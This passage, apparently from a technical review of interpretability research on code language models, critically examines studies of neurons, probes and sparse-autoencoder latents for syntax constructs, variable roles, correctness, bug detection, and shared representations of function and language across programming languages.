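The explanation also doesn't fit `Return`, which Wilam places with the loops and conditionals even though a `return` statement has no nested body. Another possibility is that the six resemble each other because of where the activations are measured. The experiment reads only the last token of each prompt, which may be right next to the keyword in a short statement but at the end of the body in a for loop. Reading the activations at the keyword and at several later tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

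Wilam also arranges the concepts in four tiers: node types without a keyword, the six short statements, the other node types with keywords, and builtins. The tiers are a ranking, not a tree of kinds. Wilam puts the node types without a keyword first on the grounds that the model can only represent them structurally, but this tier wasn't measured, because checker prompts need a keyword.

The results may also depend on the unusual model, which is sparse in both its activations and its weights. Wilam describes only the sparse activations, with most entries of each MLP output exactly zero. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who generally keep the largest quarter of the values at such points (512 of 2,048), but they call this constraint mild and mainly constrain the weights. Sparse weights encourage the model to give each concept its own neurons, so concepts may look more separate here than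 in an ordinary model. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies the share of zero weights from none to 90% to measure how it affects claims about circuits.

### The same test on ordinary models

*CSP-Atlas* covers one model and includes no causal test. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) extends the method to two ordinary code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and to Rust.

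In Qwen, the Python tiers are in the same order as before, with average concept fractions of 31% for the six short statements, 9% for the other node types and 2% for builtins. This order does not hold for all code models, since in DeepSeek the other node types average 15.1%, slightly above the six short statements at 14.4%, with builtins at 6%.

The two models' results are more similar for individual constructs, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python, where 1 would mean the same order. But 34 of the 58 concepts are builtins, which have low fractions in both models. The gap between builtins and the other concepts would produce some correlation even if the order within each group differed completely between the models.

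Qwen and DeepSeek also differ in where constructs separate most clearly from keywords. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, this happens around layer 19 for Python and layer 17 for Rust. In DeepSeek, which has 32, it happens at layer 6 or 7 for both languages. Wilam contrasts these results with an earlier finding by Yin, Gu and Shen that a code model handles syntax in its early layers. That finding may be true of only some models.

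Comparing languages can help separate constructs from keywords, because some constructs have the same keyword in Python and Rust and others don't. Wilam measured the percentage of concept-only neurons shared by matching constructs in the two languages. Iteration shared 34% in Qwen and 53% in DeepSeek. Function definitions, which use `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust, shared only 4% and 15%. Wilam attributes the low figure in Qwen to the constructs' different surface forms. The keyword may therefore still influence these sets of neurons, even though the checker prompts were supposed to remove its effect.

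For Rust, clustering suggested a group of nine concepts related to types, including `Enum`, `Option` and `Copy`. In Qwen, their neuron sets overlap far more than those of random groups of the same size (average similarity 0.535, compared with 0.112). The group looks like a category that isn't apparent from the keywords' spelling. However, the test that confirmed the group used the same neuron sets as the clustering, which makes a strong result more likely. Wilam did not find the group in DeepSeek.

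The causal test covers only Python in Qwen. Wilam set a construct's concept-only neurons to zero in one layer and measured the change in the log probability of the target token. If the neurons represent the construct, the log probability should fall more on prompts with the construct than on checker prompts, and this difference should be larger than when the same number of random neurons are set to zero. The table gives the change on construct prompts minus the change on checker prompts, at the layer with the largest effect.

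| Construct | Neurons | Concept-only | Random | Wilam's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 | passes |
| `Try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 | passes |
| `While` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 | passes |
| `Assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 | passes |
| `FunctionDef` | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 | marginal |
| `For` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 | marginal |
| `Break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 | fails |

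The effects are small. A change of −0.054 lowers the probability by about 5%, and the −0.015 for `For` lowers it by about 1.5%. Choosing the layer with the largest effect may also exaggerate them. `Break` fails even though it was one of the six short statements and the most distinctive concept in the sparse model. The test gives some evidence that Qwen uses neurons specific to `import` or `while`, but very little that it uses neurons specific to the for loop.

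The information could also be outside these neurons. Wilam trained probes to distinguish construct prompts from checker prompts, and they were right at least 97.6% of the time at every layer of Qwen, including for constructs with few concept-only neurons. Wilam concludes that the model represents such constructs in patterns too weak to pass the threshold. That is plausible, but the probes could also be detecting other differences between the prompts, such as what kind of token comes last. A harder test for `For` would use list comprehensions like `[x for x in items]`, where the keyword is part of working code but the AST has no `For` node.

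## Program behaviour: what variables do and whether code is correct

The lines `total += price` and `i += 1` have almost the same syntax tree. Inside a loop, though, `total` accumulates data from outside, while `i` steps through values that are predictable before the program runs. To represent this difference in behaviour, a model has to relate several parts of the program.

Early evidence that models can represent program behaviour came from *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023). Jin and Rinard trained a model on small programs that move a robot around a grid, then used probes to read the robot's position and direction after each instruction. The training text showed the grid only before and after the whole program.

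### Eleven roles for variables

*An Experiment on Using Roles of Variables in Teaching Introductory Programming* (Sajaniemi and Kuittinen, 2005) describes a role as a stereotypical use of a variable and reports that ten roles cover 99% of the variables in beginners' programs. Vasson and colleagues use eleven roles.

| Role | What the variable does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | `limit = 4` |
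| Stepper | Moves through values predictable from the start | `i += 1` |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `item` in `for item in items` |
| Follower | Trails another variable | `prev = node`, just before `node` moves on |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value of a series | `line = f.readline()` in a loop |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | `best` in `largest` |
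| Gatherer | Accumulates values | `total += price` |
| One-way flag | Has two possible values and changes at most once | `found = True` |
| Container | Gains and loses elements | `queue.append(job)` |
| Organizer | Only has its elements reordered | `names.sort()` |
| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | `tmp` when swapping two values |

In `largest`, `items` is a fixed value and `item` is a walker. Changing the loop's body to `best = max(best, item)` removes the `if`, but `best` is still a most-wanted holder. If the body is just `best = item`, `best` takes on every item in turn and becomes a most-recent holder.

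The roles form a flat list. For example, no general "holder" role covers both most-recent holders and most-wanted holders. Experiments with these roles can therefore test whether a model represents one level of abstraction above syntax, but not whether it groups roles under more general concepts.

### Labelling variables without running the code

Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that assign roles to variables by static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Their software converts each file into a graph of its syntax, the order in which statements can run, and the flow of data between them. The rules label a variable a most-wanted holder if a loop compares a candidate with the variable's current value and replaces that value only if the candidate is better. A call to `min` or `max` also qualifies. Every other assignment to the variable must fit the role too.

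The resulting collection has 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, with 3.5 million variables, about half of which have a role. Fixed values account for 74% of the role labels, while only 1,499 labels are for most-wanted holders and 724 for followers.

To check the software's labels, a person labelled 660 variables without seeing them. The sample deliberately included variables with misleading names, so its error rates do not apply to the whole collection. The software found all the most-wanted holders, and 90.5% of the variables it gave that label were correctly labelled. It found only 58% of the steppers and 47% of the most-recent holders. Some variables used as negative examples in the experiments therefore probably do have the role, which limits how well any predictor can score.

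### Four ways to read a role from activations

In ordinary code, a classifier could find steppers just by looking for short names near a `for`. Vasson and colleagues therefore paired each variable that has a role with a variable in the same language that lacks the role but has similar surrounding code, for example in the number of loops and assignments. The test set has 4,238 pairs, none of them in Ruby.

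They studied five models with ready-made autoencoders: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.5 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At four layers of each, they tried to predict each role from:

- the full residual-stream activation, using a linear probe
- the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, using the same kind of probe
- the 64 latents that best separated the classes in training, combined by a probe
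- a single latent chosen from those 64

Comparing the full activation with its reconstruction shows what the autoencoder loses, and comparing 64 latents with one shows whether a role has its own latent.

The main measure is average precision. It ranks the variables by score, finds the share of variables at or above each true example that are true examples, and averages these shares. A predictor that gives every variable the same score gets 0.50, because half the variables are true examples. The probe on the full activation averaged 0.90 over roles, models and layers, and the single latent averaged 0.72.

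The table gives the range across the five models for two further results. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The last column covers pairs in which an edit removes the variable's role.

| Predictor | AUROC, matched pairs | Share of edited pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
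| Reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| 64 latents | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| Single latent | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

On matched pairs, 64 latents do almost as well as the whole reconstruction, but no single latent comes close. Feature splitting could produce this pattern. If one latent fired on most-wanted holders that use `if` and another on those that use `max`, each would miss many examples, but together they would cover most of them. These scores don't distinguish feature splitting from a second possible explanation, in which the dictionary has no latents for roles and the probe identifies roles by combining latents for comparisons, loops and assignments.

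The scores are also less impressive next to those of a classifier that has no access to the model and uses only short character sequences from the code up to the point where the researchers read the activation. For most-wanted holders, its average precision is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the full activation and 0.75 for the single latent. Even after matching, code that searches for a maximum has a typical look, so a high score on matched pairs does not by itself show that a model represents the variable's behaviour.

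The activations contain more information about variable roles than the models can give in their answers. Vasson and colleagues gave twelve models the definition of a role, the code and up to eight worked examples, and asked whether a variable had the role. The best, Gemma 3 27B, was right 72% of the time on balanced pairs and had an average precision of 0.77. This is well below the probes' performance, although the probes had thousands of training examples and the two tests used different pairs.

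### Edits that change the role

To test the behaviour itself, Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role while most of the surrounding code stayed the same. In one example, `total += result` becomes `total = result`, which turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. Language models reviewed the edits, leaving 1,698 pairs of original and edited programs. The models saw the intended change, so their reviews were not blind, and no person checked the reviews independently.

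A predictor ranks a pair correctly if it scores the original higher than the edited version. The probe on the full activation ranked between 81.3% and 87.7% of pairs correctly, depending on the model, compared with 75.0% for the text-only classifier. Variable names alone gave exactly 50%, the same as guessing, because the edits don't change them. So the activations reflect the behaviour that defines a role somewhat better than simple text patterns do.

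Accuracy depended heavily on where the researchers read the activation. At one layer of each model, it was only 50% to 59% at the variable's own name in the assignment, often before the edited expression appears. It was 79% to 92% at the end of the statement and 86% to 92% at a mention of the variable inserted afterwards. Most of the signal is therefore present even without the inserted mention.

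Accuracy at ranking edited pairs was 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points lower with reconstructions than with full activations, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in all five models. An autoencoder learns to minimise total error, so it may drop a component that matters for a variable's role if that component makes up little of the activation's length. If the difference between `best = item` with and without the `if` accounts for 1% of the squared length, omitting it adds only that much to the error. Any hierarchy built from these dictionaries would therefore lack some of the information about behaviour.

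The probes did much worse when they had to give a yes-or-no answer. Vasson and colleagues set a threshold for each probe using matched pairs, then applied it to the edited programs. The probes still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role they had just lost. Some invented scores show how this can happen alongside good ranking:

| Variable | Score | Answer with a threshold of 0.5 |
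|---|---|---|
| `best` in `largest` | 0.9 | Most-wanted holder |
| `best` after removing the `if` | 0.7 | Most-wanted holder |
| A variable from an unrelated function | 0.2 | Not a most-wanted holder |

The probe ranks the first two rows correctly but gives the same answer for both. The edited variable is still named `best`, starts as the first item and changes inside a loop, all of which may raise its score. The negative training examples were variables from other programs, so the probe could reduce its error by relying on such cues.

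The published figures fit this explanation. The average of the share of originals accepted and the share of edited versions rejected was between 0.61 and 0.64. Since the probes rejected only about 30% of the edited versions, they must have accepted over 90% of the originals. A probe's score therefore seems to depend largely on the typical setting of a role and less on the behaviour. Training probes on edited pairs would help show whether they can detect the behaviour without relying on the setting.

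### Renaming the variable

A variable's name could also reveal its role, since programmers tend to call a most-wanted holder `best` or `max_value`. The researchers replaced both variables' names with neutral ones in 100 matched pairs per role. The AUROC for full activations fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. On the same pairs, the AUROC for a classifier that uses only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance.

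The probes therefore rely little on the variable's own name. But the edit left all other names and comments in place, so if `best` in `largest` becomes `v1`, the function's name still suggests a search for a maximum. Individual answers also changed for 10.8% of the variables with the role and 12.4% of those without it.

A role should also be recognisable when it is written in different syntax. For most-wanted holders, the probes found 99% of the variables updated by a guarded replacement, as in `largest`, and 97% of those updated with `min` or `max`. This is the best evidence in the study for a representation above the level of syntax, but it is limited because, at the thresholds used, the probes also accept many variables that lack the role.

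Steppers look more tied to syntax. The single latents detected 90% of the steppers that a for loop updates, but only 62% of the others. Even with the full activations, the AUROC for steppers ranged from 0.68 in JavaScript to 0.97 in Python. Differences between languages could explain part of the gap between for loops and other updates, but the gap remains within Python, where the latents detected 90% of for-loop steppers and 75% of the others, on a few dozen examples.

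### Latents for something broader than the role

The best single predictor of most-wanted holders in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B is a latent that a public database describes as "highest or lowest extremes". It fires on `min = x` in a search for the smallest item, but also on `maxim = max(L)`, where no variable tracks the best value so far. It also fires on ordinary prose, such as a sentence about finding the lowest fares.

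Other roles have similar latents. The latent for one-way flags responds to Booleans (true-or-false values) in code and in an English description of one. The latent for steppers responds to loop variables and indexing, including the phrase "the i'th color".

On the edited programs, these latents are close to useless as predictors of the role.

| Role | Latent's description | AUROC, matched pairs | AUROC, edited programs |
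|---|---|---|---|
| Most-wanted holder | Highest or lowest extremes | 0.848 | 0.474 |
| One-way flag | Boolean data types | 0.949 | 0.354 |
| Stepper | Loop variables and iterators | 0.764 | 0.536 |

The Boolean latent scores below chance (0.5), so it tends to fire more strongly after the edit. This could happen if an edit makes a flag switch back to `False`, which breaks the role but adds another Boolean value to the code.

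In these cases, a single latent predicts a role because the role usually comes with a broader concept. The study found no latent for the "most-wanted holder" role itself, so it doesn't show that the model represents "extremes" as the parent of that role, which would require a representation of each. The concepts do have the one-sided relation expected of a parent and child, since every most-wanted holder involves some notion of a best value, but many mentions of extremes involve no such variable. Better evidence would be a second latent that fires only where the "extremes" latent does, and stops firing once an edit turns `best` into a most-recent holder.

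Several of the other selected latents correlate with a role but have no other plausible link to it. One latent in layer 9, described as "assignment with value", was selected for two roles, with high activation predicting a most-recent holder and low activation predicting a follower. The latent selected for temporary variables is described as "training data, passwords, dates, books". Among thousands of latents, one will always be the best predictor of a role, whether or not the dictionary contains the concept.

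### Steering a model towards a role

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether steering with such latents changes the roles in the code a model writes. They used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of short Python tasks with three tests each. They tried eleven latents in each of the two smaller Gemma models and nine in Gemma 3 12B, covering five roles.

To test whether a latent could add a role, they used tasks where the reference solution uses the role but the model's own program doesn't. They added the latent's direction at every generated token, chose the strength on half of the tasks, and counted how often the role appeared in the other half. With one representative latent per role in Gemma 2 2B, no role appeared in more than 19% of cases.

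Steering did change some of the syntax that usually goes with a role. Among programs that could still be parsed, adding a stepper latent raised the share that called `range` by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and by 9 in Gemma 3 4B. The latents may therefore influence a common way of writing a stepper more than the role itself.

To remove a role, the researchers changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the residual stream along the latent's direction d. Each output y of an attention or MLP block becomes

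y − (y · d) d

where d has length 1. In the table, each case is one latent tested on one task where both the reference and the model's original program had the role.

| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

The roles often disappeared, but mostly because the programs broke. As a control, the researchers removed ten random latents from the same layer for each latent they tested. The role disappeared and the tests passed only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than with the random latents. For adding roles, the difference was 0.9 to 1.9 points. All six 95% intervals included zero.

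Removing the latent for most-wanted holders from Gemma 2 2B made the role disappear every time, but so did removing at least one of the random latents used as controls. Without several controls, the first result could have been mistaken for strong evidence that the model needs the most-wanted-holder latent.

A further experiment chose the steering strength more cautiously, requiring that correctness hardly fall. It tried directions from both probes and latents at strengths of 1%, 3% and 10% of the typical activation's length. In ten of eleven combinations of model and role, the best choice was no steering. The exception was most-wanted holders in Gemma 2 2B, where the probe direction added the role in three of five test tasks and the latent direction in four. Each direction produced only one program that both had the role and passed its tests, as did a random direction.

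These experiments provide no good evidence that the models use role directions to plan code, but they are a hard test. The unsteered models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 tasks, in order of size, so there were few correct programs to preserve. A correct program that loses a role can pass its tests only if the model finds a different solution. For `largest`, the model would have to switch to something like `return max(items)`, which requires more than deleting a concept.

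Steering repaired some programs. For example, it turned a stub that just returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent item that used a most-wanted holder. But such repairs were rare (eight in 292 cases for the two smaller models), and at least two of the repaired programs lacked the role that steering was meant to add.

### Do latents represent correctness?

A program is correct if it does what its task requires. Tahimic and Cheng looked for latents that represent correctness in Gemma 2 2B, also using MBPP. They had the model attempt each problem, tested its code, and compared the latents on problems it solved with those on problems it failed.

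The latents were read from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so they can't detect whether a finished program is correct. At most, they can indicate whether the model is likely to succeed, perhaps because a problem is easy or resembles its training data.

The researchers excluded latents that fire often on general text. To predict success or failure, they chose from the remaining latents those whose average strength differed most reliably between solved and failed problems. For steering, they chose those whose firing frequency differed most between the two groups.

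The latent for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821, and the one for predicting success 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. However, the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, and F1 depends heavily on how common the predicted outcome is. A rule that always predicts failure would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, so

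F1 = 2 × 0.701 × 1 ÷ (0.701 + 1) = 0.82

| | F1 with the latent | F1 if the answer is always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failure | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Predicting success | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The failure latent is no better than this rule by F1, and the success latent is slightly better than the equivalent rule for success. The apparent asymmetry comes from the model failing most problems. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, was about 0.6 for both latents, a weak signal.

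Steering by adding the direction associated with success fixed 4.04% of the failed programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the model's usual success rate, steering on 1,000 problems would repair about 28 programs and break about 44. Tahimic and Cheng therefore suggest steering only when the failure latent predicts an error, but that latent is such a weak predictor that it would be hard to choose the right cases.

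Removing the same direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for a control latent. The broken programs often contained only comments or nothing at all. This suggests that the direction helps the model start writing code, which is a much broader function than making the code correct. The only control latent also came from layer 1, while the tested latent was in layer 16.

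### Finding bugs in Java functions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) collected 740 buggy Java functions from three datasets, each paired with its repaired version. They ran both versions through GPT-2 Small and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and measured how much each latent changed between the two versions. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the latents that changed most to tell buggy functions from repaired ones.

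| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 with latents | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval (Java version) | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma |

Half the functions are buggy, so always answering "buggy" gives an F1 of 0.67. The latents did no better than this on HumanEval, the only dataset with artificially inserted bugs. The best score comes from the smallest dataset, where about 36 functions, a fifth of the total, were used for testing. Some of that score may be luck, since there were many layers and numbers of latents to try.

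The classifiers did better than several alternatives, including GraphCodeBERT trained further on the same task. But Melo and colleagues did not train a classifier on the original activations, so their results don't show whether the autoencoder helped. In the study of variable roles, the original activations were consistently better than the latents.

The method of choosing latents also favours ones that respond to edits over ones that respond to bugs, because it ignores whether a latent's activation rises or falls. A latent that increases in half the repairs and decreases in the other half can rank as highly as one that always increases. The random forest then has to find a consistent difference, which could be superficial. Repairs often add a check for missing values, so a classifier could do fairly well by labelling functions with more checks as repaired. Melo and colleagues warn that the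 latents may reflect token patterns and not anything the model has inferred about the code.

Correctness is a relation between a program and its purpose, whereas constructs, roles and algorithms describe the program itself. Even a reliable latent for correctness would therefore not add a level to the hierarchy of programming concepts. For example, changing `>` to `<` in the function `largest` introduces a bug, but renaming the function `smallest` makes the code correct again. A latent for correctness should change after the first edit and change back after the second. A representation of the role of `best` should stay the same throughout, because that role is the same in all three versions.

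## Algorithm, language and strategy: concepts that combine

A Java translation of `largest` still finds the largest item. What a program computes and the language it is written in vary independently, so a code model could use one "largest item" concept for every language or learn a separate one for each.

### What the middle layers decode to

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, looked for shared concepts in two Meta models. CodeLlama 7B is an older general model with further training mainly on code, and Llama 3.1 8B is a newer general model. Both had to translate short pieces of code between seven programming languages (21 pairs). Each prompt gave four example translations and then a new snippet to translate.

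The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer, which uses the model's final step to turn that layer's residual stream into scores for the next token. They then checked whether the ten most likely tokens were English words, keywords from any of 22 programming languages, or both, like `while`.

In one example, CodeLlama translates a for loop from Java into Rust, whose syntax for a range of numbers is two dots (`..`). The intermediate layers decode to words such as `range`, `until` and `interval`, which occur in English or other programming languages but are not keywords in Java or Rust.

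In both models, English words and keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. From around layer 15 of 32, they became more likely than the correct next token, then less likely as the correct token's probability rose. Most of the decoded tokens were English. Among the programming languages, the output language contributed the most keywords, followed by C++ and C#, while the input language had less influence.

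C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists, so they would get more matches even by chance. The logit lens also can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a representation of "range of numbers" that belonged to no particular language would still decode to some token, quite possibly an English word. The results are therefore consistent with the models using a shared set of concepts, but they don't establish that the models translate code by way of English.

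Kargaran and colleagues also compared whole snippets. They counted a snippet as aligned if its activations were more similar to those of its own translation than to those of any mismatched snippet. Alignment rose through most of the network and reached about 0.9 on average just before the final layer. C# aligned best overall, with Java and the other C-like languages close behind. Python and PHP aligned best with JavaScript.

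However, the snippets came from a website that keeps variable names consistent across languages, so shared names could account for some of the alignment. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) shows how much names can help when searching for versions of the same program in the same seven languages. For Java programs, 68% of the six closest matches were correct with SAE latents, weighted to favour rare ones, and 58% with dense vectors. Matching words, also weighted by rarity, got 70% because the versions keep their identifiers. Renaming the identifiers in each version would make this a better test of whether latents represent what programs compute.

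### Neurons for one language or for several

To find neurons specific to a language, Kargaran and colleagues ran the two models on code in 11 languages, including HTML, and on English Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these numbers to add up to 1, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is a language's share and the sum runs over all twelve languages. A neuron that is equally active in all of them has an entropy of ln 12, about 2.48. If it is active only in Java and C#, and equally often in both, the entropy is ln 2, about 0.69. If it is active only in Python, the entropy is zero. The researchers chose the same number of low-entropy neurons for each language, and the same neuron could count for more than one.

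Most of these neurons were in the first five layers, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons specific to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce that language's exact tokens.

Kargaran and colleagues then switched off each language's neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language. In Llama 3.1, predictions usually worsened most for the language whose neurons were switched off, but the difference was less clear for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, only the English neurons had a clearly specific effect. The researchers suggest that CodeLlama's training on code led it to share neurons between programming languages, but two related models are too few to test this.

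*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) selects neurons by how strongly they fire and how sensitive the model's loss is to them. It too finds neurons for single languages and others that matter for code in general. It also reports that the neurons reflect family relationships between programming languages. Languages might therefore form a kind-of hierarchy, with a concept such as "C-like language" above Java and C#, but overlapping neurons alone don't show that a model represents the parent concept.

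### Estimating an edit from other languages

Christensen and colleagues edited a language model's internal state to test whether the model can change the function while keeping the language. Similar activations and shared neurons don't show this. Their additive model from the first section approximates the internal state Z as the sum of a shared part and separate terms for the function, Z_F(f), the language, Z_L(λ), and the implementation strategy, Z_S(s).

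Each prompt begins with a task description, such as a request for a Python function that adds up the digits of a number, and ends with a suffix of formatting instructions that is the same for every task. For each token, an attention block stores a key, which affects how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which they can copy. In a standard transformer, Z consists of the keys and values stored for the suffix. Because the suffix is always the same, differences in Z between tasks must come from the description.

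Suppose the aim is to turn "digit sum" into "digit product" in Python. The researchers estimate the edit without using any Python prompts:

1. In each of the other languages, they average the states for prompts that ask for a digit product.
2. They do the same for prompts that ask for a digit sum, and subtract this average from the first.
3. They average the differences over the languages.
4. They add the result to the state for the Python prompt and let the model write the program.

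In symbols, the edit is

Δ = mean over λ ≠ Python of [ Z̄(product, λ) − Z̄(sum, λ) ]

where Z̄ is an average state. If the additive model is exactly right, the shared part and the language terms cancel, leaving Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum). But suppose each state also has a component specific to the combination, such as "digit sum in Python". The edit would then contain the average of these components for other languages and none of the component for Python. The edit can therefore only succeed if the components specific to Python are small or unimportant.

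While writing the program, the model could attend to the words "sum of the digits" in the description again, which would work against the edit. The researchers therefore mask the tokens that name the edited factor, so that after the suffix the model can only get this information from what it has already stored. Qwen3.6-27B also has a running memory, separate from its keys and values, so the researchers edit that as well.

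Masking only makes sense for models that store enough information in the suffix. Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models on 31 tasks in ten languages (310 problems) and required each program to pass six tests. The most capable models tended to be best at writing correct programs with the description masked. For the main experiments, the researchers chose three of these models, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. As a control, they used an instruction-tuned version of Pythia, a much weaker code model.

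### Transport, installation and composition

The three tests differ in how much of the task the original prompt specifies.

| Test | Original prompt | Edit | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Digit sum in Python | From digit sum to digit product | Digit product in Python |
| Installation | Python, no function | From no function to digit product | Digit product in Python |
| Composition | No function or language | Add digit product and Python | Digit product in Python |

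Composition is the most direct test of the additive model, because the researchers estimate the two edits separately and then add them.

The edits mostly worked in the three chosen models. For comparison, the researchers also added random vectors of the same length and made edits towards a wrong value, because a model that has lost the description might produce the right program by luck. Combining concepts became harder when strategy was added as a third factor. Each success rate comes from only 36 trials, or 72 when strategy is involved, and the four functions are closely related: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the count of even digits. It is not yet known whether the same method could turn a sorting algorithm into a search through a graph.

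Shared wording could also inflate the results, because the prompts used to estimate an edit normally describe the task in the same words as the prompt being edited. When Christensen and colleagues varied the phrasing, the edits still mostly worked, but less often. The drop was larger for edits estimated only from the target's own language than for edits averaged over other languages, so averaging may remove some of the effect of wording.

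Strategy was less independent of language than function was. The researchers took a state from a prompt that asked Gemma-4-31B for an iterative solution in Haskell, which has no loop statements, and used it to change the strategy of a Java program. The result was valid Java, but it processed the digits as a stream and combined them with a reduction, much as a Haskell programmer might. Asked in words for iteration in Java, the model wrote a different program. "Iteration" may therefore mean something different in each language. Christensen and colleagues accordingly replace the strategy term with

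Z_S(s) + δZ_S(s, λ)

where the second part is a correction for the combination of strategy and language. Averaging over several languages tends to remove this correction, which may be why strategy edits worked better when the researchers estimated them from the target's own language and function.

The relative importance of function and language also changes with depth. Christensen and colleagues had each model solve 20 tasks in every language and measured how much of the variation in activations each factor explained. In the chosen models, function explained more than language in the middle layers, but language explained more in the earlier and later layers. In Pythia, language explained more throughout.

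### Equal predictions from different internal states

A model that represents each function once for all languages needs fewer dimensions. In an example from Christensen and colleagues, a function takes ten dimensions and each of 20 languages needs five of its own. Storing the function separately for every language would take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions, while storing it once would take 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers generally tend to keep factors in separate, perpendicular subspaces, even when this makes the representation less accurate.

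Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences to test whether predicting the next token is enough to produce such a structure. Three "functions" set the pattern of the symbols; one, for instance, rarely repeats a symbol. Eight "languages" determined which tokens stood for the symbols, though most tokens were common to all languages. Some stretches consisted of blank tokens, which carried no information about the function or the language and served as the shared suffix.

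One version of the model could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, so it had to pass information about the function and language forward as earlier tokens went out of range. The other had dense attention, so it could always attend to the whole sequence. After the models had processed four blanks, the researchers masked the first 36 tokens, then tried to compose a function and a language by editing the stored state at the blanks.

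| | Eight-token window | Dense attention |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss above the minimum (nats) | 0.00076 | 0.00084 |
| Composition succeeds | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Estimated belief in the target function after composition | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The last row is an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions favour the target function. A model with no information about which of the three functions applied would get 0.33. Both models predict almost perfectly, but only the first stores a reusable state at the blanks, so good performance isn't evidence enough that a model has such a representation. The dense model also had half as many layers, so the size of the attention window may not explain the entire difference.

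The dense model may still have concepts of function and language despite its failure. It needs information about both to predict so well, but it can get that information from the earlier tokens each time instead of storing it at the blanks. The same may be true of large models. In Mistral-Small-3.2, edits at the suffix mostly failed, and masking the description badly damaged the model's programs. Christensen and colleagues suggest that such a model may store the relevant state elsewhere, for example in the description or in the program it has written so far. The three models they succeeded with were selected for storing information in the suffix, so the results don't show how common such storage is.

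### From one example to another language

A stored state could contain little more than a compressed request. To test this in another experiment, the researchers gave the model a program without saying what it computed. They took the suffix state from that prompt and put it into a prompt with no example, then asked for the same function in a different language.

The researchers used four digit-based functions with invented names. Two have simple descriptions: *vantril* counts the distinct digits of a number, and *thulep* subtracts the smallest digit from the largest. The other two are more arbitrary. *Kanex*, for example, adds 1 to each digit and sums the results. With ten languages, each function gives 90 pairs of example language and target language, for a total of 360. They tried the transplant only for pairs where the model could still write the program after they masked the example.

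| Model | Pairs that work with the example masked | Transplants that work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 of 360 | 263 of 282 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 of 360 | 248 of 260 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 of 360 | 173 of 177 |

No program passed when there was no transplant or when the edit was random. Transplants succeeded in at least 93% of the pairs tried, but in only 48% to 73% of all 360 pairs, because the models often couldn't write the program without attending to the example.

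The stored state also isn't a copy of the example's text. When Gemma-4-31B wrote a program in the same language as the example, it reproduced the example exactly in 39 of 40 trials. With the example masked, it never reproduced it exactly, but 31 of its 40 programs were still correct.

Averaging states over several example languages sometimes kept the general part of a function but lost the specific part. In Gemma-4-31B, the average state for *kanex* produced an ordinary digit sum in all ten target languages, while states from single examples produced *kanex* correctly in 42 of 50 cases. The familiar digit sum may therefore be more consistent across languages than the extra step that makes *kanex* different. But the average state worked well for *kanex* in the two other models.

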